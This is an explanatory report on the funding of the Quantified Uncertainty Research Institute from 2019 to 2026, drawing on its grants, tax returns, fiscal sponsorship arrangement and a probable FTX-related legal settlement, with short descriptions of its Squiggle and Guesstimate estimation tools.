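# Funding of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), 2019 to 2026

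## What QURI is and how to read its financial records

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that builds software and does research on estimation and forecasting. Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, founded it in 2019 and led it until June 2026, when QURI stopped new work and kept only its main tools running. Most of its money came from funders close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good.

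### Purpose and people

Gooen (2026), in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, wrote that the original idea was to run projects combining software with epistemics, the methods by which people arrive at accurate beliefs, mainly for researchers to use. According to QURI's page on a donation site, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, society will cope better with whatever happens if governments and large philanthropies make much better decisions, so QURI preferred technology that could spread widely within 5 to 30 years.

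The staff never grew beyond a few people. Nuño Sempere joined in 2020 and did research for some years, and Slava Matyuhin joined in 2022 as a software engineer. In the year before June 2026, QURI was mainly Gooen, with contractors.

Gooen was president of the board. Its other members over the years were Ben Goldhaber, Jacob Lagerros, Andrew Critch and Abigail Olvera. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of QURI's main funders, credits Critch with establishing the fund and helping to develop its selection method. Public records do not show whether he had any part in SFF's decisions about QURI.

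QURI depended on gifts partly by choice. Gooen had started Guesstimate, the first of QURI's tools, as a company in 2016 but found it hard to turn into a business. When QURI appealed for 2025 funds, one reader asked whether the work belonged in a for-profit company. Gooen answered that the market for numerical tools is narrow, that venture investors would push for more lucrative products, and that effective altruists want different things from most paying companies. QURI did some consulting on the side.

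### What the software does

Guesstimate and Squiggle both let a user calculate with ranges in place of single numbers. Suppose a charity expects a programme to cost between $50,000 and $200,000, and thinks that each $1,000 will help between 2 and 20 people. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, the calculation takes three lines:

```
cost = 50 to 200     // thousands of dollars
effect = 2 to 20     // people helped per thousand dollars
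cost * effect
```

Squiggle converts each range into a probability distribution, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the lower number and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. For positive numbers, it uses a lognormal distribution, which includes only positive values and has a long tail on the high side. It then multiplies the two distributions, treating them as independent.

The middle estimate is about 630 people, with a 90% range from roughly 165 to 2,400. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a range of 100 to 4,000, which is too wide because cost and effect will seldom both be at the same extreme. The average is about 880, well above the middle estimate, because a few very good outcomes pull it up. A charity that used single best guesses would miss both the range and the difference between the average and the middle estimate.

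Guesstimate does the same sort of calculation in a spreadsheet-like grid. In the appeal for 2025, Gooen wrote that Guesstimate was still much more popular than Squiggle, though its use was slowly declining, and that Squiggle was more powerful but harder to learn.

The other tools need only a sentence each:

- Squiggle Hub is a website where users write, store and share Squiggle models.
- Squiggle AI uses a language model to write a first draft of an estimate in Squiggle.
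- Metaforecast gathered forecasts from many platforms into one search page.
- Foretold was an early site for recording and comparing forecasts.
- RoastMyPost uses language models to review blog posts and other writing.

GreaterWrong's *QURI*, an index of forum posts, lists an overview of Squiggle from November 2020, while QURI's *About* page dates Squiggle's early-access release to 2022. Money that QURI received before 2022 could therefore have paid for Squiggle's development.

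### How the funders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and their evaluation, and donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, make the grants. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the method it uses, the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each of several recommenders draws a curve for every application, showing how much good an additional dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might rate the first $50,000 for an organisation highly and the next $50,000 much lower. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far to defer to each. Software simulates where the money would go under many ways of dividing the decision among the recommenders. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the funder can make final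 adjustments.

SFF's method is designed to favour an application that at least one recommender is excited about over one that everybody mildly likes, so a grant from SFF is weak evidence of broad agreement about an organisation. The amounts in SFF's lists are recommendations, and SFF warns that some grants may never happen. Some organisations also receive a "speculation grant", an advance before the round ends. If the final recommendation is larger, SFF deducts the advance from it, so adding the two figures counts the same money twice.

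The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations through EA Funds, a platform for giving to effective altruist causes, and makes many small grants. A small group of fund managers decides on applications, typically with one manager looking into each and the others then voting. The LTFF has published its reasons for many of its grants, whereas SFF's table usually gives an amount and the words "general support".

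The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the crypto exchange FTX during 2022. It made grants in three ways: through an open call for applications, through grants its own staff sought out, and through a regranting programme, in which people outside the fund received budgets and proposed recipients. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. Gooen did not include the fund in his list of thanks in June 2026, but he recalled in the comments that it had been interested in QURI's field for a while.

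Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, relies on salaried specialists. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page, it had made grants related to forecasting since 2015 and gave the subject its own programme in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which covered AI, forecasting and sound reasoning and closed in February 2026, describes the procedure. Applicants send a short proposal, and if it looks promising, a grant investigator asks for more information and works out a final budget with them. Staff mainly judge how likely the project is to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions if it does. They expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years of work.

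The same call lists Squiggle AI as existing work in the area, so the staff knew of QURI's tools. But Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds.

Gooen's list of supporters also includes several independent donors and the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. Individuals don't have to publish their gifts, so readers usually can't find a list of them.

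### Reading a Form 990

Most US charities must file a yearly return with the tax authority, and anyone may read it. The full version is Form 990. A charity with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file the shorter Form 990-EZ. The charity database Cause IQ lists a 990-EZ from QURI for 2021 and a full 990 for 2022.

Four parts of the return matter most here:

- Revenue is what came in during the year, with gifts and grants on a separate line from sales.
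- Expenses are what the charity used up during the year, under headings such as salaries, contractors and rent.
- Officers' pay covers the president, treasurer and secretary by name, with the hours they work. Ordinary employees of a small charity usually appear only within the salary total.
- Net assets are what the charity owns minus what it owes at the end of the year. For QURI this is almost all cash.

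The return also includes the charity's own short account of its work that year. The tax authority does not assess the quality of that work.

Charities list their large donors in an attachment to the return, Schedule B, but the public version omits the names. The website Siviq republishes returns field by field, and its copy of QURI's 2024 return, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Inst*, has only "RESTRICTED" in each donor field. QURI did not have to file Schedule B for 2023. Another attachment, Schedule A, gives five years of support and a total for the largest contributors, also without names. The rule is different for grants QURI makes, and Siviq's copy of the 2023 return, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, lists the Confido Institute in Prague as a recipient. To find out who funded QURI, readers have to look in funders' lists or in what QURI itself published.

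The timing of revenue causes more trouble than the missing names. QURI's returns for 2023 and 2024 use accrual accounting. Under this method a charity generally counts an unconditional grant as revenue in the year when the donor commits the money, even if the work will take several years. It counts expenses as they arise. Suppose a foundation pays a charity $300,000 in January for three years of work, and the charity spends $100,000 a year:

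| | Revenue | Expenses | Result for the year | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $300,000 | $100,000 | +$200,000 | $200,000 |
| Year 2 | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | $0 |

The charity looks rich in the first year and seems to collapse in the second, although nothing about it changed. Siviq's automatic scores are misleading in the same way. They put QURI's revenue growth in the 2nd percentile of similar charities for 2023 and in the 100th percentile for 2024, although a very small team was working mainly on Squiggle in both years. Net assets are a better guide to how long a charity can keep operating, but only if it holds all its money itself, which QURI stopped doing in 2023.

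### Fiscal sponsorship

Since 2023 QURI has had a fiscal sponsor, the research charity Rethink Priorities. A fiscal sponsor receives money and employs people on behalf of another project. QURI already had its own charity and kept it to hold what its About page calls "key organizational assets", while Rethink Priorities took over operations and employment.

A gift made under this arrangement moves as follows:

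1. The donor pays Rethink Priorities and specifies that the money is for QURI. SFF's list for 2024, for instance, has a column for the "receiving charity", and QURI's row has Rethink Priorities in it.
2. Rethink Priorities counts the gift as its own revenue, takes its fee and sets the rest aside for QURI.
3. Rethink Priorities employs QURI's staff and pays their salaries, taxes and health care from that money.
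4. At the end of the year Rethink Priorities reports the income and the spending in its own return, together with those of its other projects.

None of this has to appear in QURI's return. The clearest sign is the return for 2024, which lists Gooen as working one hour a week for no pay, although he described himself in the appeal for 2025 funds as one of QURI's two full-time employees. Both can be true because the return covers his role as an officer of QURI's own charity, while his job was with the sponsor.

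Rethink Priorities' accounts do not easily fill the gap, because QURI is a small item in a large total. *Rethink Priorities*, Impala Digital's profile of the charity, puts the direct costs of the projects that Rethink Priorities supported in 2023 at $5.1 million. Rethink Priorities left spending by such projects out of the main budget figures in its review of that year for donors.

Gooen put the overhead of QURI's sponsor, Rethink Priorities, at 14%. He did not specify whether the sponsor takes 14% of each gift or adds 14% to the project's costs. The difference is small, since a $100,000 gift would leave $86,000 for the work in the first case and about $87,700 in the second. The sponsor does administrative work that a team of two would otherwise have to do itself or pay someone else to do. Its services to projects include recruitment, visa applications and support for events.

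QURI's own charity also paid money to Rethink Priorities. It still had savings when the arrangement began, and its returns for 2023 and 2024 both include an expense labeled "Fiscal Sponsor Fee". The label doesn't show whether this is only the percentage fee or also includes money that QURI transferred to pay its staff. Any such transfer would be an expense for QURI and revenue for Rethink Priorities, so adding the two charities' figures together would count it twice.

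QURI's returns should therefore cover nearly all of its income and spending up to 2022. After that, they cover only one of two pools of money, so a grant can appear on a funder's list but not in QURI's revenue without either record being wrong. Gooen's public posts are the only source that combines both pools in one budget, and he gave those figures in round numbers while asking for money.

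## 2019 to 2021: the first grants and the first tax returns

The earliest grants behind QURI's work went to Gooen personally. The LTFF gave him $20,000 in November 2018 and $70,000 in March 2019, before QURI's charity had any recorded income. SFF recommended $200,000 for QURI itself in 2020. QURI's revenue was about $290,000 that year and less than $2,500 in 2021.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Gooen

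The $20,000 was for the basic setup and initial testing of an online community of forecasters, researchers and data scientists within effective altruism. They would predict numbers that effective altruist organisations cared about, such as how many people would change their career plans in 2020 because of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Organisations could then use the predictions to set priorities. According to *November 2018* (2018), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on that round, the managers relied on Gooen's experience with Guesstimate, on conversations some of them had had with him, and on their belief that such a project could be very valuable if it worked. The fund made that round's decisions quickly to finish before the end-of-year giving season.

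A few months later Gooen applied for more. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) confirms the $70,000, with a payout date of 21 March, and includes parts of his application. He expected to spend most of the money on programming. Engineers are expensive, he wrote, and he wanted to be able to offer possible hires some security. The application described two pieces of software:

- Foretold was a forecasting site that handled full probability distributions. A user predicting next year's visitors to a website, for example, could enter a whole curve of possible numbers instead of one best guess. Gooen had begun testing it, and people at several organisations had told him they would use it once it had certain features. He thought the hard part would be handling more than 1,000 active questions at a time.
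- Ken was a project to help organisations keep structured data, in effect private versions of Wikidata, the public database connected to Wikipedia. Gooen was starting to integrate it with Foretold.

Gooen proposed to judge the work in the short term by user activity, upvotes on the discussion site LessWrong and comments from researchers. These measure interest in the work but not whether it improves anyone's decisions. He hoped to set up proper evaluations later.

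Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, also worked on LessWrong, and his main argument applied to both projects. He wrote that people trying to improve the long-term future do not agree on what counts as progress, so they need ways to work on problems together and record what they learn. He thought there might be many easy ways to improve the design of online platforms for this. He found forecasting promising because research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had shown a simple prediction platform outperforming major government institutions such as the CIA. Habryka also considered Guesstimate innovative and very well made, and had generally found Gooen's judgment good in person.

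Habryka's biggest concern was that people might not use Foretold. The developers of PredictionBook, an earlier site for recording predictions, had struggled to attract users, and he wrote that Guesstimate had "faltered", with few users and little interest from industry. But he countered that many such projects will fail before one succeeds, and that the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting effort, did have a steady supply of forecasters. He added that others could build on Gooen's published thinking even if Foretold never caught on.

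Foretold needed both forecasters and organisations that would change their plans because of a forecast. Habryka's reply addresses only the first need. The Good Judgment Project's success in recruiting forecasters is no evidence of whether organisations would act on forecasts. Habryka wrote that he had not had time to set out his general views on forecasting platforms, so he may have had an answer that he did not publish.

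The fund gave Gooen the full amount he asked for. In the same round it gave $70,000 to Metaculus, a prediction site with about 10,000 registered users, which had asked for $150,000. Habryka held back partly because nobody worked on Metaculus full time, a worry he did not raise about Gooen. The two grants tied for second largest in the round, which totaled $875,150. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had allowed the fund to take more applications.

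### A later assessment by a colleague

Two years on, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at how the recipients from these two rounds had done. He was already working at QURI, and Gooen had suggested the study. He spent a short time on each grant, mostly searching the web, and rated 23 of them:

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
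| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and did not name them. The rated and unrated grants total $998,650, slightly more than the $970,650 the fund paid out in the two rounds, so Gooen's grants are almost certainly in one group or the other. They were probably among the five, since Gooen led the organisation where Sempere worked.

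No assessment of these grants is public. Sempere showed his grant-by-grant assessments to some of the fund's managers but published only two, as examples, because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. One of the two was of a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow run by Slava Matyuhin, who joined QURI the following year. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected.

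By then Gooen had also been a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, according to its *May 2021* (2021). He was one of three, supervised by the regular managers, in a round of 27 grants, none of which went to QURI. Within three years he had received money from the fund, helped it choose other grants and prompted a study of its past decisions. The study is therefore not an outside check on the fund or on Gooen, but it gives a useful rough picture of what happened to the fund's early grantees.

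### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first grants

SFF's grants were the first large sums for QURI as an organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three before 2022, all from the same round and all for general support, which left QURI free to decide how to use them:

| Round | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | SFF's donor-advised fund | $120,000 |
| First half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $60,000 |
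| First half of 2020 | Jed McCaleb | $20,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donors recommend where the money should go. McCaleb is an entrepreneur who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. The gifts from the two named individuals total $80,000, which excludes the largest of the three gifts.

The only organisations that received more than QURI in that round were LessWrong ($430,000) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation ($340,000). The much better known 80,000 Hours received $180,000. QURI was about a year old and had spent hardly anything, so the recommenders must have relied mainly on their opinion of Gooen and his plans. One enthusiastic recommender may have been enough, and the list does not show how many favoured QURI.

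SFF lists nothing for QURI in either of its 2019 rounds, in the second half of 2020 or in 2021. The list contains only successful applications, so it does not show whether QURI applied in those rounds.

According to the EA Forum's entry on QURI, the institute had received over $650,000 from SFF by June 2022. The entry cites two rounds, which SFF lists as $200,000 in 2020 and $461,000 in the first half of 2022, for a total of $661,000. About 70% of the money therefore came after the period covered here.

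### What the returns show

QURI's first two tax returns look very different from each other, as the figures on Siviq show:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $290,538 | $2,463 |
| Expenses | $20,892 | $85,231 |
| Result for the year | +$269,646 | −$82,768 |
| Net assets at year's end | $269,646 | $186,878 |

If all of SFF's $200,000 arrived in 2020, QURI had another $90,538 of revenue that year from sources that public records do not identify. The money could equally have come from other donors or from Gooen, who, once the charity was running, may have passed on the $90,000 that the LTFF had given him. No public record shows such a transfer, and the LTFF had paid him one to two years earlier for work he had already begun.

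The returns show that the LTFF grants were not in QURI's accounts before 2020. QURI's net assets at the end of 2020 equaled its surplus for the year, so it started the year with no net assets. The five-year table of support in the 2021 return, also on Siviq, has no entries before 2020.

QURI's revenue then fell by 99% in 2021. This looks like a loss of support, but the charity was living on the previous year's grants:

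1. QURI began 2021 with $269,646, enough for more than three years at the rate it was about to spend.
2. It received $2,463 in gifts and spent $85,231.
3. The difference, $82,768, came out of savings.
4. It ended the year with $186,878, enough for a little over two more years at the same rate.

All of these savings were in cash or similar holdings, so QURI was not waiting for promised donations. A charity that has lost its funders usually cuts its spending, but QURI spent about four times as much in 2021 as in 2020. SFF also gave another grant in 2022, more than twice the size of its first. QURI may have sought money in 2021 and failed to get it, which a tax return would not show. Over the two years, QURI took in $293,001 and spent $106,123, or 36% of it.

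Most of the 2021 spending was on Gooen's work:

| Expense in 2021 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll costs | $55,104 | 65% |
| Contractors and professional fees | $18,485 | 22% |
| Everything else | $11,642 | 14% |

Gooen received $47,339 in salary and $3,846 in benefits for full-time work, a total of $51,185. Siviq ranks this total above the top officer's pay at 93% of similar small charities. The comparison means little because most of these charities evidently have unpaid officers. QURI apparently paid no officer in 2020 and still ranked above 76% of them.

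The total for salaries was $3,919 more than Gooen's pay. An employer's share of federal payroll tax on his salary would be about $3,600, and state charges could account for most of the rest, so Gooen was almost certainly the only employee on QURI's payroll in 2021. If QURI paid Sempere or any programmers that year, the money must have come from the $18,485 for contractors. That amount would not have paid for a full-time engineer in Berkeley, and on this form it also includes fees for professionals such as accountants.

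The largest items under "everything else" were $3,216 for office expenses and $2,596 for travel. On the return, QURI entered all $68,208 of its programme spending in the box for grants to others. It cannot have given that much away, because $73,589 of the $85,231 it spent went to salaries and contractors. Whoever prepared the return probably used the wrong box.

### What the money produced

Foretold was the main product of the LTFF period. The site was already working when Gooen applied for the $70,000, so the grant paid for further development. User numbers would be the best test of Habryka's concern, but neither the fund's report nor QURI's returns include them. QURI later wound the site down.

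In March 2021, Sempere and Gooen introduced Metaforecast, which avoided part of the problem that had worried Habryka. A new forecasting site has to persuade people to make predictions there. Metaforecast used predictions from other platforms, so it needed readers but no forecasters of its own.

The Forecasting Innovation Prize was meant to encourage other people to do research in new areas. According to the return for 2021, QURI divided $1,000 among ten people. The same return lists $1,465 under awards and does not explain the other $465. Prizes averaging $100 could reward someone for writing up an idea but could hardly pay for the research behind it.

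In the return, QURI described the rest of its 2021 work as a mix of writing and software engineering. The writing included Sempere's study of the LTFF's grantees, which grew out of QURI's wider interest in evaluating effective altruist projects. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor to it had already done something similar. He found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the others. He also found that a lack of results online was weak evidence of failure, because some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

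QURI was also working on Squiggle by late 2020. Its tax returns don't break down spending by project, so they don't show how much went to Squiggle, Foretold, Metaforecast or research.

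## 2022 to 2023: the largest grants, Squiggle and the FTX bankruptcy

QURI took in $679,300 in 2022, more than in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 combined. Nearly all of it came from two grants, $461,000 from SFF and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund. QURI used the new income mainly to release Squiggle and develop it further. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and QURI's own charity received almost nothing in 2023. In 2024 the charity paid a legal settlement of $200,000, the same amount as the FTX Future Fund grant.

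### The two grants and the 2022 return

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its grant to QURI under the first half of 2022 and names Jaan Tallinn as the only funder and "General support" as the purpose. It was the sixth largest of 32 grants in that round. Two other forecasting projects also received large grants: $346,000 for the Social Science Prediction Platform and $343,000 for Manifold Markets, a prediction market site. Rethink Priorities, which became QURI's fiscal sponsor a year later, received $150,000.

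The EA Forum's entry on QURI lists $200,000 from the Future Fund as of June 2022 but doesn't include a purpose. The money was probably for Squiggle. When QURI announced the language that year, it wrote that the Future Fund had recently begun experimenting with Squiggle to estimate the value of different grants.

Together the two grants come to $661,000, which leaves $18,300 of the year's revenue for all other donors. The figures for both years, from Siviq and Cause IQ, are:

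| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $679,300 | $1,498 |
| Expenses | $284,817 | $278,862 |
| Result for the year | +$394,483 | −$277,364 |
| Net assets at year's end | $581,361 | $303,997 |
| Gooen's pay | $68,719 | $36,095 |

QURI spent more than three times as much in 2022 as in 2021. Gooen's pay rose, but it was only about a quarter of the year's spending. Cause IQ lists a single employee for 2022, so QURI probably paid Matyuhin, who joined that year, and anyone else on the team as contractors. At the end of the year, QURI had enough saved to keep spending at the same rate for two more years.

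The five-year table of support in the later returns lists $462,414 of the 2022 gifts under large contributors. That is close to SFF's grant alone and too small to include a second gift of $200,000 from the Future Fund. Gifts from most public charities should not be counted in this total, so the Future Fund's money may have reached QURI through another charity, or the accountant may have made a mistake.

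The LTFF, which had funded Gooen's earliest work, does not appear to have funded any of this. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the fund's 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Its list of grants up to March 2023 does not include QURI, Gooen, Sempere or Matyuhin. Their absence isn't conclusive, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants. A 2022 grant to QURI itself could be no larger than the unexplained $18,300, but a personal grant to someone on the team would not appear in QURI's return.

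The LTFF still funded forecasting software, giving Manifold's three founders $200,000 in February 2022. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who assessed the grant, noted at the time that Manifold seemed to be developing far faster than other forecasting projects, including Foretold.

### Squiggle's release and the two prizes

QURI released version 0.3.0 of Squiggle in "early access" in 2022, offering the language to people whose models had become too large for Guesstimate. A Squiggle model is plain text, so several people can edit it, compare versions and reuse parts of it. Users can also write functions. QURI's example estimated the number of piano tuners in New York in 2022, and a few more lines extended the estimate to any later year, with the uncertainty growing over time.

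QURI acknowledged in the announcement that Squiggle could not use data to update an estimate, was slow on large models, and probably contained mathematical bugs. It advised people to check important numbers with other software.

It also raised the question of whether effective altruists should pay for a programming language of their own. QURI gave several reasons for thinking so:

- Large companies often build small languages for special purposes, and doing so is easier than it sounds.
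- The main alternatives were expensive commercial tools for risk analysis. Outsiders cannot easily check a charity's model if they must buy software to run it.
- Perhaps half the work was on general tools for handling probability distributions in a web browser, which other forecasting sites could use.

One reader doubted that there was much need for Squiggle. The reader wrote that Guesstimate was good enough for simple models, and that programmers with complicated ones already had established statistical tools such as Stan and PyMC3. QURI replied that those tools are designed for analysing large datasets, while Squiggle is for a person's own rough estimates. Squiggle is quicker to learn, easier for others to read, and starts almost instantly in a browser. These are real differences, but they don't show that many people need something between a spreadsheet and a statistics package.

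QURI tried to find users by offering prizes. It first offered $1,000 for interesting uses of Squiggle, split into awards of $600, $300 and $100, with entries due by 1 September 2022. Three weeks after the deadline, according to the index of posts on GreaterWrong, Sempere announced a $5,000 challenge to estimate the impact of the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends most highly. He published the winners of both in March 2023. The prizes cost about 2% of a year's spending. QURI also published around 20 blog posts and research documents in 2022.

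### The Future Fund's cost-effectiveness model

Staff at the Future Fund, one of QURI's funders, used Squiggle to build a large model called the Global Unified Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, which Gooen later described as the biggest success of QURI's tools. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did much of the work, later joined OpenAI and then started an investment fund based on his views about AI (Goldman, 2025).

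A cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a given amount of money does. The Future Fund had an obvious use for one that covered everything it paid for. At one point it counted 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including $30 million for work on biological risks and catastrophe recovery, $20 million for artificial intelligence and $8 million for "epistemic institutions", the category nearest to QURI's work. Without a common scale, staff could compare a vaccine project with a forecasting project only by intuition. Squiggle was built for calculations like this, where the inputs are very uncertain.

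Gooen dated the model to 2023, almost certainly by mistake. The Future Fund's team, including Aschenbrenner, announced its resignation on 10 November 2022, according to the Longterm Wiki. An order of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware shows that nearly all the FTX companies filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund was already trying out Squiggle when QURI announced the language, so the work, which ended when FTX collapsed, must have taken place in 2022, probably over a few months.

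The model is good evidence that Squiggle could handle a serious problem for a demanding user, but weaker evidence of demand, because the user had also given QURI $200,000 and so already believed in the project. Gooen has not described any grant the fund made or turned down because of the model. He wrote in late 2024 that no user since had been as ambitious, although people at the LTFF, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had used QURI's tools, mostly in private.

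### Living on savings in 2023

In 2023, QURI spent almost as much as in 2022 but recorded only $1,498 in gifts. Some donations may have gone to Rethink Priorities on QURI's behalf, in which case they would not appear in QURI's return. SFF lists nothing for QURI in the second half of 2022 or in 2023.

Funding was also harder to get. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF received about 90 applications a month in early 2023, up from 35 in late 2021, while the total funding available for such projects had fallen. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 and would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new standard. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million left, enough for about one month of grants.

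The 2023 return on Siviq breaks QURI's spending down as follows:

| Expense in 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and professional fees | $121,069 | 43% |
| "Fiscal Sponsor Fee" | $83,180 | 30% |
| Salaries, benefits and payroll costs | $40,212 | 14% |
| Grant to the Confido Institute | $18,000 | 6% |
| Everything else | $16,401 | 6% |

The second line, $83,180, is far too large to be an ordinary sponsor's charge. QURI's other spending that year came to $195,682, and Rethink Priorities' 14% overhead on that would be about $27,400. A 14% charge would reach $83,180 only on spending of about $594,000, more than double QURI's total spending that year.

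The most likely explanation is that most of the "fee" was money for Rethink Priorities to spend on QURI's work, including wages. Gooen's pay from QURI's own charity fell by almost half in 2023, although the return lists him as working 40 hours a week. He probably moved to Rethink Priorities' payroll around the middle of the year, and QURI would then have had to send the sponsor money for his salary. The return does not explain the fee, so this is a guess.

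The grant to the Confido Institute was the only one QURI reported that year. The return lists the relationship between the two organisations as "None" and does not state what the money was for.

Most of QURI's work in 2023 was on Squiggle. It published eight releases, taking the language from version 0.6.0 to 0.9.0. QURI had guessed in the original announcement that version 1.0 would take between three and twenty months, and by the end of 2023 it was near the slow end of that range. In August QURI launched Squiggle Hub. Before that, users had to share models by pasting the code somewhere or sending a link to QURI's online editor. Gooen wrote in 2024 that use of the site was limited, though he couldn't easily measure how many people used the editor without saving anything.

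QURI also started a newsletter and published more than 30 blog posts and three podcast episodes. According to its timeline, it took over Guesstimate too. QURI spent $563,679 on all its work over the two years. Gooen later estimated that fewer than two full-time people had worked on Squiggle, for less than two years.

### The $200,000 settlement

QURI's return for 2024, also on Siviq, lists a $200,000 expense labeled "Legal settlement" without naming the other party. The amount matches the Future Fund's grant, so QURI probably gave the money back to FTX's bankruptcy estate, the legal body that collects a bankrupt company's assets and divides them among its creditors.

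A bankruptcy estate can reclaim a gift even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Suppose a company owes its customers $100 million but has only $60 million. If it gives $10 million to charity and then goes bankrupt, its customers have $50 million to share instead of $60 million, so they have in effect paid for the donation. US law therefore lets an estate undo certain payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company received nothing of similar value in return. Someone who sold the company office chairs at a fair price can keep the money, but a charity usually can't, because a donor gets nothing back. The Future Fund made its grant to QURI only months before the bankruptcy, within the two-year period.

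FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They left out the smallest because recovering them would cost more than it brought in. More than 50 nonprofits returned about $70 million without going to court, but others resisted. *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024) reported that a different Berkeley nonprofit asked the court to dismiss FTX's $5 million claim.

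The terms varied. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruist projects, repaid everything it had received, almost $26.8 million. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and had already passed it on. The estate asked GiveWell and the other charity to repay half each, less costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. A full repayment by QURI would therefore not be unusual.

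The timing also fits. The estate generally had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, to bring such claims, and many charities settled before the deadline. QURI's 2023 return, which Gooen signed in July 2024, lists no debt to FTX or anyone else. The settlement may have come later, or QURI may have recorded it only once it was final.

No public record confirms the link. A search of FTX's court filings found no mention of QURI, but it did not cover the estate's lists of settlements. Gooen did not mention a settlement when he discussed QURI's finances in the appeal for 2025 funds. The list of donors on QURI's About page thanks the LTFF, SFF and several individuals but leaves out the Future Fund, which could be because QURI returned the money or, equally, because it preferred not to advertise a connection with FTX. A dispute with somebody else could also have ended in a payment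 of $200,000, since that is a common round number. Still, the FTX explanation is very probably right, because the amount and the year both match and QURI had few employees and no other known legal trouble. The estate filed notices of its settlements with the court, and one that named QURI would confirm this.

If the explanation is right, QURI gained only the use of the Future Fund's money for about two years. Without the grant, its income for 2022 would be $479,300, almost all of it from SFF. Its savings of $303,997 at the end of 2023 would also be misleading, because they would cover thirteen months at that year's rate of spending with the $200,000 included, but less than five without it.

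## 2024 to 2026: a funding gap, a public appeal and the end of new work

Shortly before 2025 began, QURI had raised about a quarter of the money it needed for the year and publicly asked for the rest. Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute also gave it money at some point, though public records do not show how much. QURI built two tools that use language models in this period, while its full-time staff shrank from two people to one. In June 2026 Gooen left for Google DeepMind, and QURI stopped new work.

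### The appeal for 2025

Gooen posted QURI's appeal on the EA Forum in late 2024, after SFF had decided on its grants for the year. QURI had $62,000 for 2025, all from SFF, and wanted about $200,000 more. Of the $262,000 total, about $200,000 would pay for Gooen and Matyuhin, both senior software engineers, including taxes and health care. The rest would cover servers, software, small expenses and the sponsor's 14% overhead.

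If the sponsor adds its 14% to the project's costs, about $32,000 of the budget was overhead and about $30,000 was left for everything except pay. Gooen wrote that this was at the low end of what he would prefer. An average of $100,000 per engineer, before taxes and health care, is modest for experienced programmers.

One reader thought the budget was sensible but was surprised that QURI had raised only 24% of it so late in the year. The reader also noticed that the numbers looked like an emergency, while the appeal was about expanding. Gooen replied that he wasn't sure how to present the situation, because QURI might be unable to keep its current team for another year but could use one or two more people if it had more money. He still hoped to reach five to seven people within one to five years.

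He wrote that the main funders for this sort of work were SFF and Open Philanthropy's new forecasting team. He was also talking to one donor who might cover much of the gap, but he did not want to depend too heavily on that donor.

Gooen added that QURI had a few months of reserves. Its own charity ended 2024 with $98,971, enough for about four and a half months of the planned budget. Much of the urgency was probably due to a $200,000 legal settlement the charity paid that year, without which it would have had enough for more than a year.

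Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had also shrunk. The $62,000 was 13% of its 2022 grant to QURI and about 0.3% of the $19 million it recommended in the 2024 round. Jaan Tallinn was again the funder. The whole grant came from the Main Track, the largest of three groups of recommenders. SFF also simulated a recommender with the average of all the recommenders' opinions, and QURI received nothing in that simulation. This was common even among organisations that did well. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, received $639,000 from the Main Track and nothing in the simulation. Still, the result suggests that QURI's grant depended on a few recommenders who rated it more highly than the others did.

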